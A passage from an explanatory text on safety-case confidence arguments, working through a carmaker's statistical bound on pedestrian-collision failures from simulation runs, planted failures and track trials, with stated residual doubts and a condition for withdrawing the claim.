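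A language model can estimate the missing probabilities, but the accuracy of its estimates is hard to check. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* used 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini as simulated experts to estimate how likely each defeater was to be justified. For biased task selection, the estimate was 66%, with a standard deviation of 4 points over ten repetitions. The method had done well on 100 forecasting questions with known outcomes, but this defeater has no known outcome to compare with the estimate. The agreement between repetitions shows only that the method is repeatable, since copies of one model are likely to share the same mistakes.

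Conservative bounds, such as Bishop and Strigini's, are easier to defend because they start from a stated limit on the doubt, and a reviewer can challenge that limit.

In the safety case, the team can give numbers for what it has measured and reasons for what it has judged. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) describes calculating confidence as a research topic and notes that teams often just judge whether their confidence is "adequate". A reader can't tell from that word alone how much depends on the judgement, so the team can also state how large the doubt could be before the claim fails.

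### The carmaker's argument in full

The carmaker's safety case follows this middle course. Its top claim is that, in the car's intended use, at most 3 in 10,000 encounters end in a dangerous failure.

| Claim | Evidence | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| **System:** if the tooling works, the failure rate is at most 1.46 in 10,000 | 30,000 encounters with no reported failure, and 60 of 60 planted failures reported | Measured |
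| **Tooling:** the chance that a fault makes the runs worthless is at most 1% | The checks listed below | Judged |
| **Backup:** even if the runs are worthless, the failure rate is at most 1.36 in 100 | 300 track trials in which the car always braked in time | Measured |

The evidence for the tooling claim consists of six checks:

- The harness recorded the fingerprint of the detector it loaded, and it matches the version for sale.
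- A separate program recalculated every contact from the recorded positions.
- Another program confirmed that all 30,000 runs reached the pedestrian.
- The detector performed similarly on simulated and real images of the same streets.
- A second simulator with its own collision library gave the same verdicts on a sample of encounters.
- An independent reviewer approved the qualification of the tooling, which nobody changed during the campaign.

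These checks don't add up to exactly 1%. The team explains why it considers 1% a cautious limit, and the reviewer can disagree.

Three measured results enter the calculation: the clean runs, the planted failures and the track trials. The team uses 98.3% confidence for each, so the chance that any of the three bounds is wrong is at most 5%. This changes the 3 in the 3/n rule to about 4.1. The clean runs then give a bound of 1.36 in 10,000, and dividing by a detection rate of at least 0.934 raises it to 1.46. Adding the doubt about the tooling gives

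0.000146 + 0.01 × 0.0136 ≈ 0.00028,

or 2.8 in 10,000, which the team rounds up to 3. Whether that is safe enough is a separate question, which depends on the limit the carmaker set under ISO 21448.

The safety case also states how large the judged doubt about the tooling can be while the top claim still holds. The limit is about 1.1%. Without the track trials, it would be about 0.015%.

The team leaves these doubts open and gives its reasons for accepting them:

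- **Kinds of failure nobody planted.** If these make up 10% of real failures and the tooling misses them all, the bound is just under 3 in 10,000. At 20% it is 3.2, and the claim fails. The team has planted faults from past incidents and from outside engineers, but it can't measure this share.
- **Dusk.** The image comparison covered only a few streets at dusk, so the simulator may still make some pedestrians too easy to see.
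- **Shared planning.** The same engineers planned the simulations and the track trials, so they may have overlooked the same people in both. A reviewer from another project checked both plans for missing groups.
- **Dummies.** The track trials used dummies, which don't move or reflect light exactly as people do.

A reviewer who finds the first of these too risky could ask the team to claim 4 in 10,000 instead, or to plant more kinds of failure.

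Finally, the safety case states that the team would withdraw the top claim if the car failed dangerously on a real road and the tooling passed the same event when the team reconstructed it in the simulator. A road failure alone would not be enough, because a rate of 3 in 10,000 allows for some. But if the simulator shows the car braking in time where the real car hit someone, the tooling has missed a real failure and may have missed others among the 30,000 runs.

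The carmaker needs a way to learn of such failures. Paterson and colleagues include monitoring after deployment in the last stage of AMLAS, so that the team can notice when the assumptions behind its argument no longer hold. The carmaker appoints an engineer to receive every collision report, have the collision reconstructed and, if necessary, withdraw the claim without the sales department's approval. The simulations then don't count as evidence until the team has found and repaired the fault. This leaves only the backup claim, which the new collision may also cast doubt on.
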